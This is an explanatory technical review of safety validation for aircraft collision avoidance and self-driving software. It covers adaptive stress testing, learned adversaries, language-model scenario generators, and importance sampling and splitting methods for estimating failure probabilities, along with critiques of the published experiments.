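Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) included the cross-entropy method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. They tested the flight-path predictor of a commercial flight management system still in development. The search varied twelve waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the winds at each. A run failed if the predicted length of a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius.

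Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failing runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the developers' navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random sampling | 5 | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| AST | 4,394 | run 61 |

The lack of failures among the navigation database routes matters most in practice, because developers already checked those routes to find such failures. The 4,394 failing runs represent far fewer defects. AST again kept returning to failures it had already found, and Moss and colleagues note that some of them differ only slightly. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, which a real flight plan is unlikely to contain. AST was also the only method to find failures with waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn overshot its end by about three nautical miles.

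AST's advantage over random sampling is smaller if the aim is to find one failure to fix. Random sampling needed about twice as many runs as AST to find its first failure, and both counts come from a single experiment with one initial seed. The cross-entropy method was at a disadvantage because the researchers started it from waypoints about one nautical mile apart, instead of the 50 that the disturbance model treats as typical. The failures it found were therefore extremely unlikely.

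The reward also favours severe failures more than it seems to. A passing run's reward is its log density minus its miss distance. For a failing run, the researchers multiply the same quantity by 100 as a bonus, but this lowers the reward when the quantity is negative. Suppose a route has a log density of −200, roughly that of twelve waypoints in their model. A turn that is 27 feet off has a miss distance of −100 on their scale, so its reward is (−200 + 100) × 100 = −10,000. A passing run with the same log density and a miss distance of 400 gets −600. The search would avoid the mild failure and favour turns at least 74 feet off, where the reward is no longer negative.

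Moss and colleagues conclude that AST's failures were also more likely than those from random sampling, with a relative score of 13.1. This score is hard to interpret because the formula they give divides one mean log density by another. Both are negative here, so a ratio above one would mean that AST's failures were less likely. The score may instead be a ratio of densities, but even then the random sampling figure comes from only five failures.

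Later work replaced the tree search with neural networks. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, presented in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They used a smaller failure zone of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, and trained the program that chooses disturbances with proximal policy optimisation, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It performed significantly better than tree search. They also make a good argument for guided search in independent testing, which is meant to find problems that nobody foresaw. Random testing is less suited to this because someone often has to direct it at likely trouble spots.

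In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023) applied AST to software trained by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart. NASA's *AdaStress* is an open-source implementation of AST.

### Perfect sensors and obedient pilots

The simulator in the ACAS X tests left out sensor noise, one of the main reasons collision avoidance fails in practice. Real sensors have bearing errors that persist from one reading to the next. ACAS X keeps a probability distribution over the other aircraft's position to account for such errors, and tests with perfect readings can't show how well that part works.

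Real pilots also don't always follow TCAS advisories. According to The Air Current, the FAA has said that 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, and that compliance drops significantly closer to the ground. If the two pilots in an encounter decide independently, both comply about 46% of the time. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

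Stress testers still have a reason to assume that pilots obey. If the search could decide whether a pilot obeys, with these probabilities, ignoring a climb advisory would carry a penalty of log 0.35, or about −1.05, the same as a single push of 1.45 in the wind-drift example. The search would probably reach failure this way over and over, and the testers would learn little about the advisories themselves. A sensible campaign would run both kinds of search, one with obedient pilots to look for faults in the logic and one where pilots can disobey to show how much depends on them.

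Flight tests covered some of what the simulator left out. Katz and colleagues describe a nine-month evaluation in which airline pilots flew with ACAS X across the United States. The evaluation led to changes in the logic for traffic alerts and in the algorithms that track other aircraft. The stress tests could hardly have revealed the need for either change, because their simulator ignored the effect of traffic alerts and assumed perfect sensors.

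### ACAS X since the tests

RTCA, the US body that sets standards for avionics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that the AST results contributed to the certification case, and in 2020 the paper said wide deployment was expected in the near future. But AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* reported in June 2026 that ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, was approved in European airspace but no aircraft was using it. US rules require it only on aircraft with an entirely new type certificate, so a product manager at ACSS, which makes these systems, doesn't expect it in service until 2035 to 2040. ACSS plans to certify the version for large drones in 2027 and the one for helicopters around 2029.

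Interest in aircraft collision avoidance grew after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. TCAS worked as designed, because the collision happened below the altitude at which it stops issuing advisories. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that airliners switch to ACAS X and that the FAA study whether the new system could safely give advisories closer to the ground. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* announced in December 2026 that negotiators had agreed on a bill requiring ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast.

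Because the rollout is so slow, aircraft with TCAS and aircraft with ACAS X will encounter each other for many years. The two systems use the same coordination messages, but *Adaptive Stress Testing* did not test how they behave together, because all the aircraft in each encounter carried the same system.

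## Learned adversaries in driving tests

Tree search has to start over for each new starting position, and the seed list it returns works only from that position. A neural network can learn a more general solution called a *policy*, a function that takes the current situation and returns the next disturbance. In driving tests, the policy usually controls pedestrians, other cars or the noise in the tested car's sensors. It receives the same kind of reward as tree search, so it scores highest when it causes a crash with likely disturbances.

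For each disturbance, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program draws a value. After each batch of runs, the program adjusts the network's weights so that disturbances that led to a better return than expected become more probable. Common algorithms, such as trust region policy optimisation, limit how far one batch can change the policy, because an unlucky batch could otherwise undo earlier progress. The network produces similar outputs in similar situations, so what it learns from one run also applies to others, which isn't possible with seeds.

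### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) compared a trained policy with tree search on a deliberately simple test. A car drives at 25 mph toward a crosswalk with one or two pedestrians. Its software is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The software treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle and ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped off the kerb. At each step, the search chooses six numbers per pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

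In the table, a score closer to zero means a likelier crash.

| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, policy | Score, tree search | Score, tree search with sensor noise removed | Score, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
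| Two, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The policy found the higher-scoring crash every time, but its advantage in simulator steps is less clear. Koren and colleagues report that it used less than 1% of tree search's steps, but in the second test it used 43%. Both figures come from multiplying the average for a single tree search by 100, to represent the repeats needed for confidence in the result. Compared with one tree search, the policy used about a sixth of the steps in the first test and a sixteenth in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. In that test, the pedestrian only has to keep walking to meet the car, so a search finds the crash quickly without training.

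More than half of the gap in scores comes from sensor noise. In tree search, one seed sets all the numbers for a step, so the search can't keep a useful acceleration and discard the noise that came with it. The policy can learn to set the noise close to zero, but real sensors always have some noise, so a crash with almost none is untypical.

The score also reflects likelihood poorly. The penalty for each step is log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, so a policy can lower its total penalty by concentrating its disturbances in a few large steps. In the wind-drift example, a single push of 12 would incur a penalty of 2.6 and ten pushes of 1.2 would incur a total of 7.9, although the ten pushes are far more likely.

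### Hidden state and many starting positions

This policy had to read the simulator's state, which many simulators don't expose. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaced it with a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. The network's only input at each step is the disturbance it chose at the previous step. This is enough because the sequence of disturbances determines the simulator's state, as the list of seeds does in tree search, and the network's memory can summarise that sequence.

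They then added the starting position to the input, so that one policy could cover a continuous range of positions and speeds for the car and the pedestrian. Covering these five quantities with separate searches would take 32 searches if each quantity were divided into two intervals, and 243 if each were divided into three.

Starting from the centres of the 32 regions, tree search found a crash in 21 cases, the older policy in 29, and recurrent policies trained separately for each centre in 30. The single general policy found a crash in only 25, but its best crash scored −98.9, against −125.5 for the best of the others. It found a crash in all 32 regions when it could try several starting positions in each and keep the best result, which is an easier task than the other methods had.

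### Whose fault is the crash?

The pedestrian was at fault in the first and third crosswalk crashes. Only the second test gave engineers something to fix, since the car could have watched for people approaching the kerb. In their 2019 work on repeated and unavoidable failures, Corso and colleagues therefore changed the reward to count only crashes caused by the tested car.

They used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors published in 2017. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. RSS defines a safe distance from the physics of braking. For a car at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, with no reaction time, the safe distance is

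d = v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here b is the braking that the rules require of the rear car, and B is the hardest braking possible for the front car. The full formula adds the distance covered while a driver reacts. There is a similar rule for sideways distance. Once both distances are unsafe, each party must respond properly, for example by braking at least as hard as b. A party that doesn't is at fault.

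Corso and colleagues count a crash as a failure only if the tested car behaved improperly in more than a set fraction of the run's steps. They trained one policy with the ordinary reward and one with the RSS reward, and drew 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the most common crash was one in which the car had done nothing wrong. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed, and the car had behaved properly because it was not moving sideways. With the RSS reward, the car was partly at fault in every crash, and in most of them it behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

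Who is at fault depends on the parameters. With the study's value of b (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity), a car travelling at 25 mph must start braking 9.1 metres before someone standing in its lane. If an engineer assumed a wet road and set b to 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity, the distance would be 15.9 metres. A car that starts to brake at 12 metres is therefore at fault only under the wet-road setting.

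The rules also apply only to what the car does once danger has arisen. A car that approaches a crosswalk too fast, then brakes as hard as the rules require when someone steps out, may be blameless under them even though slower driving would have prevented the crash. The fraction of improper steps also depends on the length of the run, since five improper steps are 25% of a 20-step run but 10% of a 50-step one.

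The new reward also gives the search less guidance because Corso and colleagues replaced the distance between car and pedestrian with the improper fraction, which is zero until a collision is imminent. All uneventful runs therefore score alike, however close they came to danger. As printed, their formula lowers the reward as the improper fraction rises, which is the opposite of their stated aim, so the sign is probably a misprint.

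Another way to avoid pointless crashes is to limit how aggressive the adversary is. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train a neighbouring car that can slow down, cruise or speed up. Its reward is sin(α) times a term for hindering the tested car, plus cos(α) times a term for its own progress, plus penalties for collisions and bad driving. The tester sets α between 0 degrees, where the neighbour only pursues its own progress, and 90 degrees, where it only obstructs. The network receives α as an input, so one trained policy covers the whole range. However, α isn't tied to how often people drive that way, so the method can't give the likelihood of a particular crash or the overall crash rate, which dense reinforcement learning aims to estimate.

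### Finding a different crash

Corso and colleagues gave the search a separate reward for new crashes so that it would not return the same one repeatedly. To compare two paths, they divided each into the same number of segments, took the centre of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centres. The reward was larger if a crash's paths were far, on average, from those of the best crashes found so far.

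The new reward was tested on two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk, where a failure meant coming within half a metre. Tree search returned 25 failures with each reward. With the ordinary reward, all 25 were the same type, in which a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. With the new reward, 15 were still of this type, but in four the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too closely. These last ten may point to a fault in the driving software, and the ordinary reward produced none like them.

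Paths do not reliably identify causes, because a sensor fault and a braking fault can produce nearly the same path, and one fault can produce many different paths. Combining the two rewards might offset the weaknesses of each, but Corso and colleagues left that to future work.

The way a tester's reward combines several aims can affect which failures it finds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared two testers that looked for runs breaking several requirements at once, such as avoiding collisions and completing the route. One used an equally weighted average of the rewards. The other drew new weights for each run and gave them to the network as an input, so that it learned many trade-offs. On six roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the tester with varying weights tended to find more violations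 and covered a wider range of situations, while the one with fixed weights found more severe violations.

### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search a cheap, simplified simulator first and then carry each crash over to a costly, realistic one. They use the *backward algorithm*, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen developed to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. The crash from the cheap simulator serves as the demonstration:

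1. The program replays the crash's disturbances in the costly simulator to get a sequence of states.
2. It trains the policy from a state near the end, here ten steps before the last.
3. When a batch of runs includes a crash, it moves the starting point back four steps and trains again.
4. It continues until it reaches the start of the run.

At each stage the policy has only a few new steps to learn, because it can already cause a crash from the later states. Random variation during training lets it depart from the demonstration and find a similar but not identical crash. Some crashes occur only because the low-fidelity simulator is inaccurate, so the program drops a candidate crash if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a crash. Rejecting a candidate usually takes little computation because the first runs are short.

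The table shows how many steps it took to find a crash at the crosswalk. "Direct search" is an ordinary policy trained in the simulator that needs more compute. "With old policy" means that training started from the network trained in the simulator that needs less.

| What the cheap simulator lacked | Cheap steps | Costly steps, direct search | Costly steps, backward algorithm | Costly steps, with old policy |
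|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine time steps (0.5 seconds instead of 0.1) | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Precise numbers (one decimal place) | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| The filter that smooths sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| A detailed lidar perception system | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The backward algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44.1% of the high-fidelity simulator steps that direct search needed, and loading the old policy, where possible, reduced this further. Whether this saves time overall depends on the speed of the low-fidelity simulator. In the third row, the backward algorithm saves 26,200 high-fidelity steps but uses 112,000 low-fidelity ones, so a low-fidelity step must be more than four times as fast to save time. In the last row, the method saves time even if both simulators are equally fast. The calculation assumes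 that the high-fidelity simulator can restart from a saved state. If it can't, the program has to replay the earlier steps each time, which removes much of the saving.

Koren and colleagues also tried the method on NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, and found a crash in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of direct search in the first row would take more than four days, but they did not run direct search on DriveSim. The tested driver was the same simple formula as in the crosswalk test.

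In some cases outside the table, training that started from the old policy found no crash, while training from scratch did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the old policy had already settled on a narrow set of disturbances and no longer explored enough. A more basic limit is that the method favours crashes that resemble those in the simpler simulator. If a crash arises from something that only the more detailed simulator models, such as glare on a camera, the demonstrations may lead the search away from it. The researchers accept this bias because they want one likely and instructive crash, but they warn that it could badly distort an estimate of the failure probability.

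### Does training beat random testing?

In 2023, Fitash Ul Haq and colleagues presented MORLOT, a reinforcement learning tester for driving software, and reported that it found more violations than random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and traced the advantage to how the program counted collisions.

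The tests ran TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data, on three short routes in the CARLA simulator and checked six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the car ahead. The published code could be set to detect collisions with the simulator's collision sensors, but by default it recorded one only when the computed distance between objects reached zero. The sensors often registered a collision while this distance was still slightly above zero, so random testing under the default setting missed most of its crashes. MORLOT didn't have this problem, because its code set the distance to the collision threshold whenever the sensors registered a collision.

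The table gives the average number of violations found in four hours, over 20 repetitions.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With sensors on for both, MORLOT and random testing were statistically indistinguishable. Neither violated more than four of the six requirements in any repetition.

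MORLOT's design made it hard to learn anything in four hours. For most requirements, its reward was one divided by the distance to a violation, and a million for a violation. Closing the gap to the car ahead from 20 metres to 10 therefore raises the reward by only 0.05. MORLOT also stored what it learned in tables, with an entry for each combination of situation and action. Nineteen variables describe the situation, so even if each had only two values, there would be about 524,000 situations, with 17 possible actions in each.

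Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the tester, giving it a single objective and replacing the tables with a neural network that can handle continuous quantities. The new tester learned an effective policy in most of the test scenarios, and it significantly outperformed random testing. Learned testers can therefore beat random ones, but a reported advantage is meaningful only if both testers detect failures in the same way.

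### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can propose crash scenarios without any training in the simulator. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two models. The "Student", OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, writes ten scenarios at a time for two hostile cars on a highway in CARLA. For each car, it lists six ten-second steps, each with a target speed and a position in one of eight cells around the tested car. The "Teacher", gpt-5-mini, reads recent results and sends the Student a line of advice when the crash rate or the time to a crash stops improving.

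In *Teach-to-Crash*, 91.1% of the scenarios ended in a crash over ten runs with the tested car's target speed at 60 mph. The rate was 77.7% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that searches the same grid, and 52.4% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator. However, PAFOT produced more crashes per simulated hour (162 against 128), and this gap widened when the tested car drove 20% slower. About 90% of the scenarios in *Teach-to-Crash* produced a crash pattern not yet seen in that run, compared with about half for PAFOT.

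These results don't clearly show that the Teacher helped. At 60 mph, scenarios written with its advice accounted for 77% of the crashes, but they also made up 78% of all scenarios. They led to a crash 90.8% of the time, slightly less often than the scenarios the Student wrote alone, at 92.6%. The Teacher steps in only when progress stalls, so it may have had the harder cases. The experiment can't show whether the advice didn't help or the cases were harder.

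Ghazal and colleagues did not include a baseline that chooses randomly from the grid. Every choice puts a hostile car next to the tested one, so random choices might also cause frequent crashes. The MORLOT result shows why this baseline matters. Their study also has no disturbance model, so it assigns no likelihood to the crashes.

A crash counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before it, the tested car had at least five metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. At 60 mph, 39.8% of the crashes were avoidable, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs, compared with 30.9% for PAFOT. At the lower speed, 80.3% were avoidable, close to ChatScene's 78.7%. RSS is instead a test of whether the tested car broke a rule, so if another car swerves into the tested car while the next lane is empty, the crash may be avoidable even though the tested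 car is blameless under RSS.

*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller et al., 2026) uses language models throughout the testing of a motion planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, from writing scenarios to adjusting the planner afterwards. From a request such as "Munich intersection with light traffic", a language model extracts the place, road types and vehicles, and ordinary programs fetch the map and simulate the traffic. Of 200 requests, 193 led to a scenario that ran, compared with 144 for Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based generator. The planner crashed in 20.0% of PlannerForge's scenarios and 6.1% of the rule-based generator's. The language model writes each scenario to match a request and gets no feedback from crashes, so the higher crash rate doesn't show that it is better at searching for failures.

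When a user asks for a change to an existing scenario, the model edits the traffic simulator's files. At least 94% of these edits were physically possible, compared with 31% for an earlier tool that wrote coordinates directly. The model can also adjust the planner's settings. On 400 scenarios, this reduced crashes from 19.0% to 8.4% and raised the success rate from 50.4% to 70.2%. All 15 adjustments, made for batches of different sizes, gave the same settings, which suggests that the model applied general knowledge of planners rather than learning from particular crashes.

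Other vehicles in *PlannerForge* follow fixed paths and don't react to the tested car. If that car brakes, the one behind may hit it, even when an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. Gao and colleagues leave tests with reacting traffic to future work.

### Searching with the planner's code

The tested software's own code can also guide the search. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, open-source software designed to drive without a human in defined conditions. Apollo sorts every traffic situation into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning at a light, and runs separate planning code for each. They extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code, but their simulator maps could support only 30. They combined these with 32 manoeuvres by one neighbouring car to make 712 starting scenarios, and a genetic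 algorithm then varied the neighbour's position, manoeuvre and speed.

Of 20,635 tests, 520 ended in a hazard, meaning a collision, a car that stopped and never moved again, or a failed task such as an emergency stop. Kim and colleagues traced the hazards by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the 520 hazards were collisions, so a tester that rewards only crashes would have missed most of them.

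One failure was a deadlock at stop signs. Apollo makes the car stop by placing a virtual wall ahead of it, and only the stop-sign scene can remove the wall. If the car recalculated its route just after its front had crossed the line, Apollo switched to the ordinary lane-following scene, leaving the wall in place and the car permanently stuck. In another case, the car detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and had room to stop, but hit it because the software that smooths the ride prevented full braking.

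Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, and the hazards disappeared with no apparent side effects. A successful patch is stronger evidence that a failure was avoidable than RSS or the amount of free space, because it shows that different software would have prevented the failure.

In a nine-hour comparison, *SafePlanner* found about ten distinct bugs and random testing found four. Removing either the code-based scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced *SafePlanner*'s count to about seven. Random testing found nothing new after the third hour, while *SafePlanner* kept finding bugs until the seventh. The comparison seems to rest on one run of each method, so chance may explain part of the difference. The approach also requires the source code and someone who understands it, so it can't test black-box systems.

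## From failing runs to a probability of failure

SafePlanner used a genetic algorithm to pick tests that would cause hazards, so the 2.5% of its tests that caused one is not the rate at which Apollo fails in traffic. Collecting more failing runs doesn't give that rate either. The tester also needs to know how often the disturbance model would produce runs like these, and how much of the failure probability comes from failures the search missed. Adding up the densities of the failing runs gives neither, because a density is not a probability.

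The *distribution over failures* is the distribution of runs that remain after sampling a very large number from the disturbance model and discarding every run that passes. A failing sequence x has density p(x) / P, where p(x) is its density under the disturbance model and P is the failure probability, and a passing sequence has density zero. The most likely failure is the sequence with the highest density. Knowing the full distribution would also give P.

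### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws failures too often on purpose and then corrects for it. Let f(x) be 1 if the sequence x leads to a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the average of f over the disturbance model:

P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

Now take another density q, the *sampler*, which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

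P = ∫ f(x) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx

This is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over sequences drawn from q. The tester therefore draws n sequences from q, runs them, and computes

estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The ratio w is the run's *weight*. If the sampler produces a failing sequence 1,000 times as often as the disturbance model would, each such run counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q is above zero wherever a failure is possible. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) calls this the coverage condition.

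In the wind-drift example, suppose the sampler draws each push from a normal distribution with mean 1.2 instead of 0. The weight of one push x is exp(0.72 − 1.2x), so the weight of a run with total drift D is exp(7.2 − 1.2D). A run that drifts exactly 12 has a weight of 0.00075, and one that drifts 15 has a weight of 0.00002. Half of the runs now fail. Averaging the weights over all runs, with passing runs counted as zero, gives the correct failure probability of 7.4 in 100,000.

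About 430 runs bring the standard error down to 10% of the answer, which means that about two-thirds of such estimates fall within 10% of the truth. Plain random testing needs 1.35 million runs for the same accuracy. Shifting the pushes further produces more failures and a worse estimate:

| Mean of each push | Runs that fail | Runs needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain random testing) | 0.0074% | 1,350,000 |
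| 1.2 | 50% | 430 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 9,700 |

With a mean of 2, the typical run drifts 20 and has almost no weight. Most of the failure probability lies just past 12, and the few runs that land there have such large weights that the estimate depends on how many of them are drawn. The best sampler would draw from the distribution over failures. Every run would then have the same weight, P, and one run would be enough, but nobody can build this sampler without knowing P.

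### A failure on the other side

If the craft also fails when it drifts 12 or more to the left, the true failure probability doubles to 14.8 in 100,000, but the sampler with a mean of 1.2 still gives about 7.4 in 100,000.

The sampler meets the coverage condition, since a normal distribution gives every push some density. But a run that ends 12 or more to the left comes up only once in about 60 trillion runs, and its weight is at least 2.4 billion. A campaign of 430 runs that included one would give an estimated failure probability above five million. About one campaign in 145 billion would include such a run, and the estimate is correct on average only because of these rare, absurd results. In practice, every campaign will produce an estimate of about half the true rate.

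The tester cannot detect this from the data. Half of the runs fail, the weights vary no more than before, and the calculated standard error is 10%. The true standard deviation of a single run's contribution is about 950, but the observed one is about 0.00015.

If the tester knows about both sides, the sampler can flip a coin for each run and use a mean of either 1.2 or −1.2 for all ten pushes. The tester then divides p(x) by the average of the two densities. This again takes about 430 runs. As Lipkis and Agogino point out, the coin flip has to cover the whole run because the pushes in a failing run are correlated. With a new flip for every push, only about 1.4% of the runs would fail.

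A *defensive mixture* protects against failures that the tester doesn't know about by drawing a share α of the runs from the disturbance model itself. q(x) is then never less than α × p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive a guaranteed bound on the failure probability. This is the certification step in DNV's workflow, which first finds the likely failure region and then concentrates the tests there. The weights stay small only if the mixture applies to whole runs. Lipkis and Agogino's sampler instead draws from the disturbance model with 5% probability at each step, which caps each step's weight at 20 but a ten-step run's weight at 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

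A defensive mixture limits the damage but does little to find the missing failures. With α at 0.1, about 43 of 430 runs are ordinary. If none of them drifts to the left, the 3/n rule shows only that such failures happen in less than 7% of ordinary runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 400,000 runs.

### Approaching the failure in stages

Choosing the shift of 1.2 required knowing the most likely failure. The cross-entropy method, which falsifiers use to search for low scores, can also find a good shift from data. The tester picks a family of samplers, such as independent normal pushes with adjustable means, and looks for the one closest to the distribution over failures. For this family, the best mean for each push is that push's weighted average over the failing runs. At the start no run fails, so the program sets an easier threshold that some runs meet, typically 1%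 to 20% of them according to Corso and colleagues, and tightens it from batch to batch. In the wind-drift example, with large batches and a 10% threshold, the mean push goes from 0 to about 0.55, then 1.05, then 1.27.

The method can only be as good as the family of distributions it fits. A distribution with one mean per push can't be centered on both 1.2 and −1.2, so failures on both sides call for a mixture. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) fits mixtures and chooses the number of components. One of its tests has three failure regions, and the boundary near the third changes abruptly as failures get rarer. Adaptive samplers then easily miss that region and give a biased estimate.

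*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities, so it doesn't need a family of samplers. In the wind-drift example, one run in ten drifts at least 4.05. Of those, one in ten drifts at least 7.36, then one in ten of those reaches 9.77, and one in ten of those reaches 11.76. About 74% of the last group reach 12, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.74 is 7.4 in 100,000. To move up a level, the program keeps the best runs, copies them to restore the original number, and makes a series of small random changes to each copy. It accepts changes with probabilities based on the disturbance model and rejects any that would take the run below the current level.

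In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that random testing would need. That rate is hard to reconcile with OpenPilot's record on public roads, where it had driven over 10 million miles. It would have failed about 8,000 times at that rate, but Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Drivers have to supervise the system and can take over, which may explain much of the gap, but the simulator or the traffic model could also make driving harder than it is on real roads.

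Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and the random changes limit which kinds of failure splitting can find. Once the level reaches 7.36, for instance, a run that has drifted to the right can't move to the left by small steps, because the steps in between fall below the level. If all the left-hand runs drop out by chance, splitting doesn't recover them.

### When the early runs mislead

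Losing one side wouldn't bias splitting in the wind-drift example, because the chance of reaching the next level is the same on both sides. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) describes a test where it matters a great deal. The system has two standard normal inputs and fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first kind of failure is 110 times as likely. But the score moves toward failure quickly as the second input rises to 2 and slowly after that, while for the first input it moves slowly up to 3.5 and then quickly. A method that keeps the early runs closest to failure therefore tends to follow the second input and may never find the likelier failure.

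They ran sequential importance sampling, a close relative of splitting, 100 times on this system. The estimates formed two clusters, one from runs that found the likelier region and one from runs that missed it. The average over all 100 was acceptable, but a tester normally has only one estimate and can't tell which cluster it came from. Repeating the campaign would reveal the problem here, but probably not on their harder test, where a dip in the score separates nearly all starting points from the most likely failure. Repeated campaigns there would tend to give similar wrong estimates.

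Their own method, niching importance sampling, looks for each failure region separately. It runs one search at a time and keeps each new search away from regions already reached. To decide whether two points belong to the same region, it runs the simulator at the midpoint between them. If the midpoint is further from failure than both points, the method treats them as belonging to separate regions. In the two-sided wind-drift example, the midpoint between ten pushes of 1.2 and ten pushes of −1.2 has no wind, so the method would keep the two sides separate. It then fits a mixture with one component for each starting point the searches found. On the system with two inputs, the search placed exactly one starting point in each region. But each comparison requires an extra simulation, and checking only the midpoint can miss a safer stretch elsewhere on the line between the points.

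### Bayesian safety validation

These staged methods need a graded score to tell them which runs came closest to failing. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, need only a pass or fail result. They fit a Gaussian process, the surrogate model from Bayesian optimisation, to predict the chance that each input fails. In every round, the program picks three new tests by three rules:

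- *Exploration* picks the input where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for likely inputs.
- *Boundary refinement* picks an input near the predicted edge of a failure region.
- *Failure sampling* draws an input from the predicted failure regions in proportion to its likelihood.

At the end, the program evaluates the surrogate on a 500 by 500 grid of inputs. It then estimates the probability of failure by adding up the likelihoods of the inputs that the surrogate predicts will fail and dividing by the total likelihood of the grid.

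Moss and colleagues tried the rules separately on a toy system with two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. They gave each version 90 runs and averaged the results over five repetitions.

| Rule | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

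Exploration alone found the fewest failures but did nearly as well as all three rules together. Boundary refinement performed very badly because, without exploration, it tends to stay at the edge of one region.

They then tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The program varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. Random testing would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Xwing, the company behind the aircraft, was using the method to supplement its certification work with the FAA.

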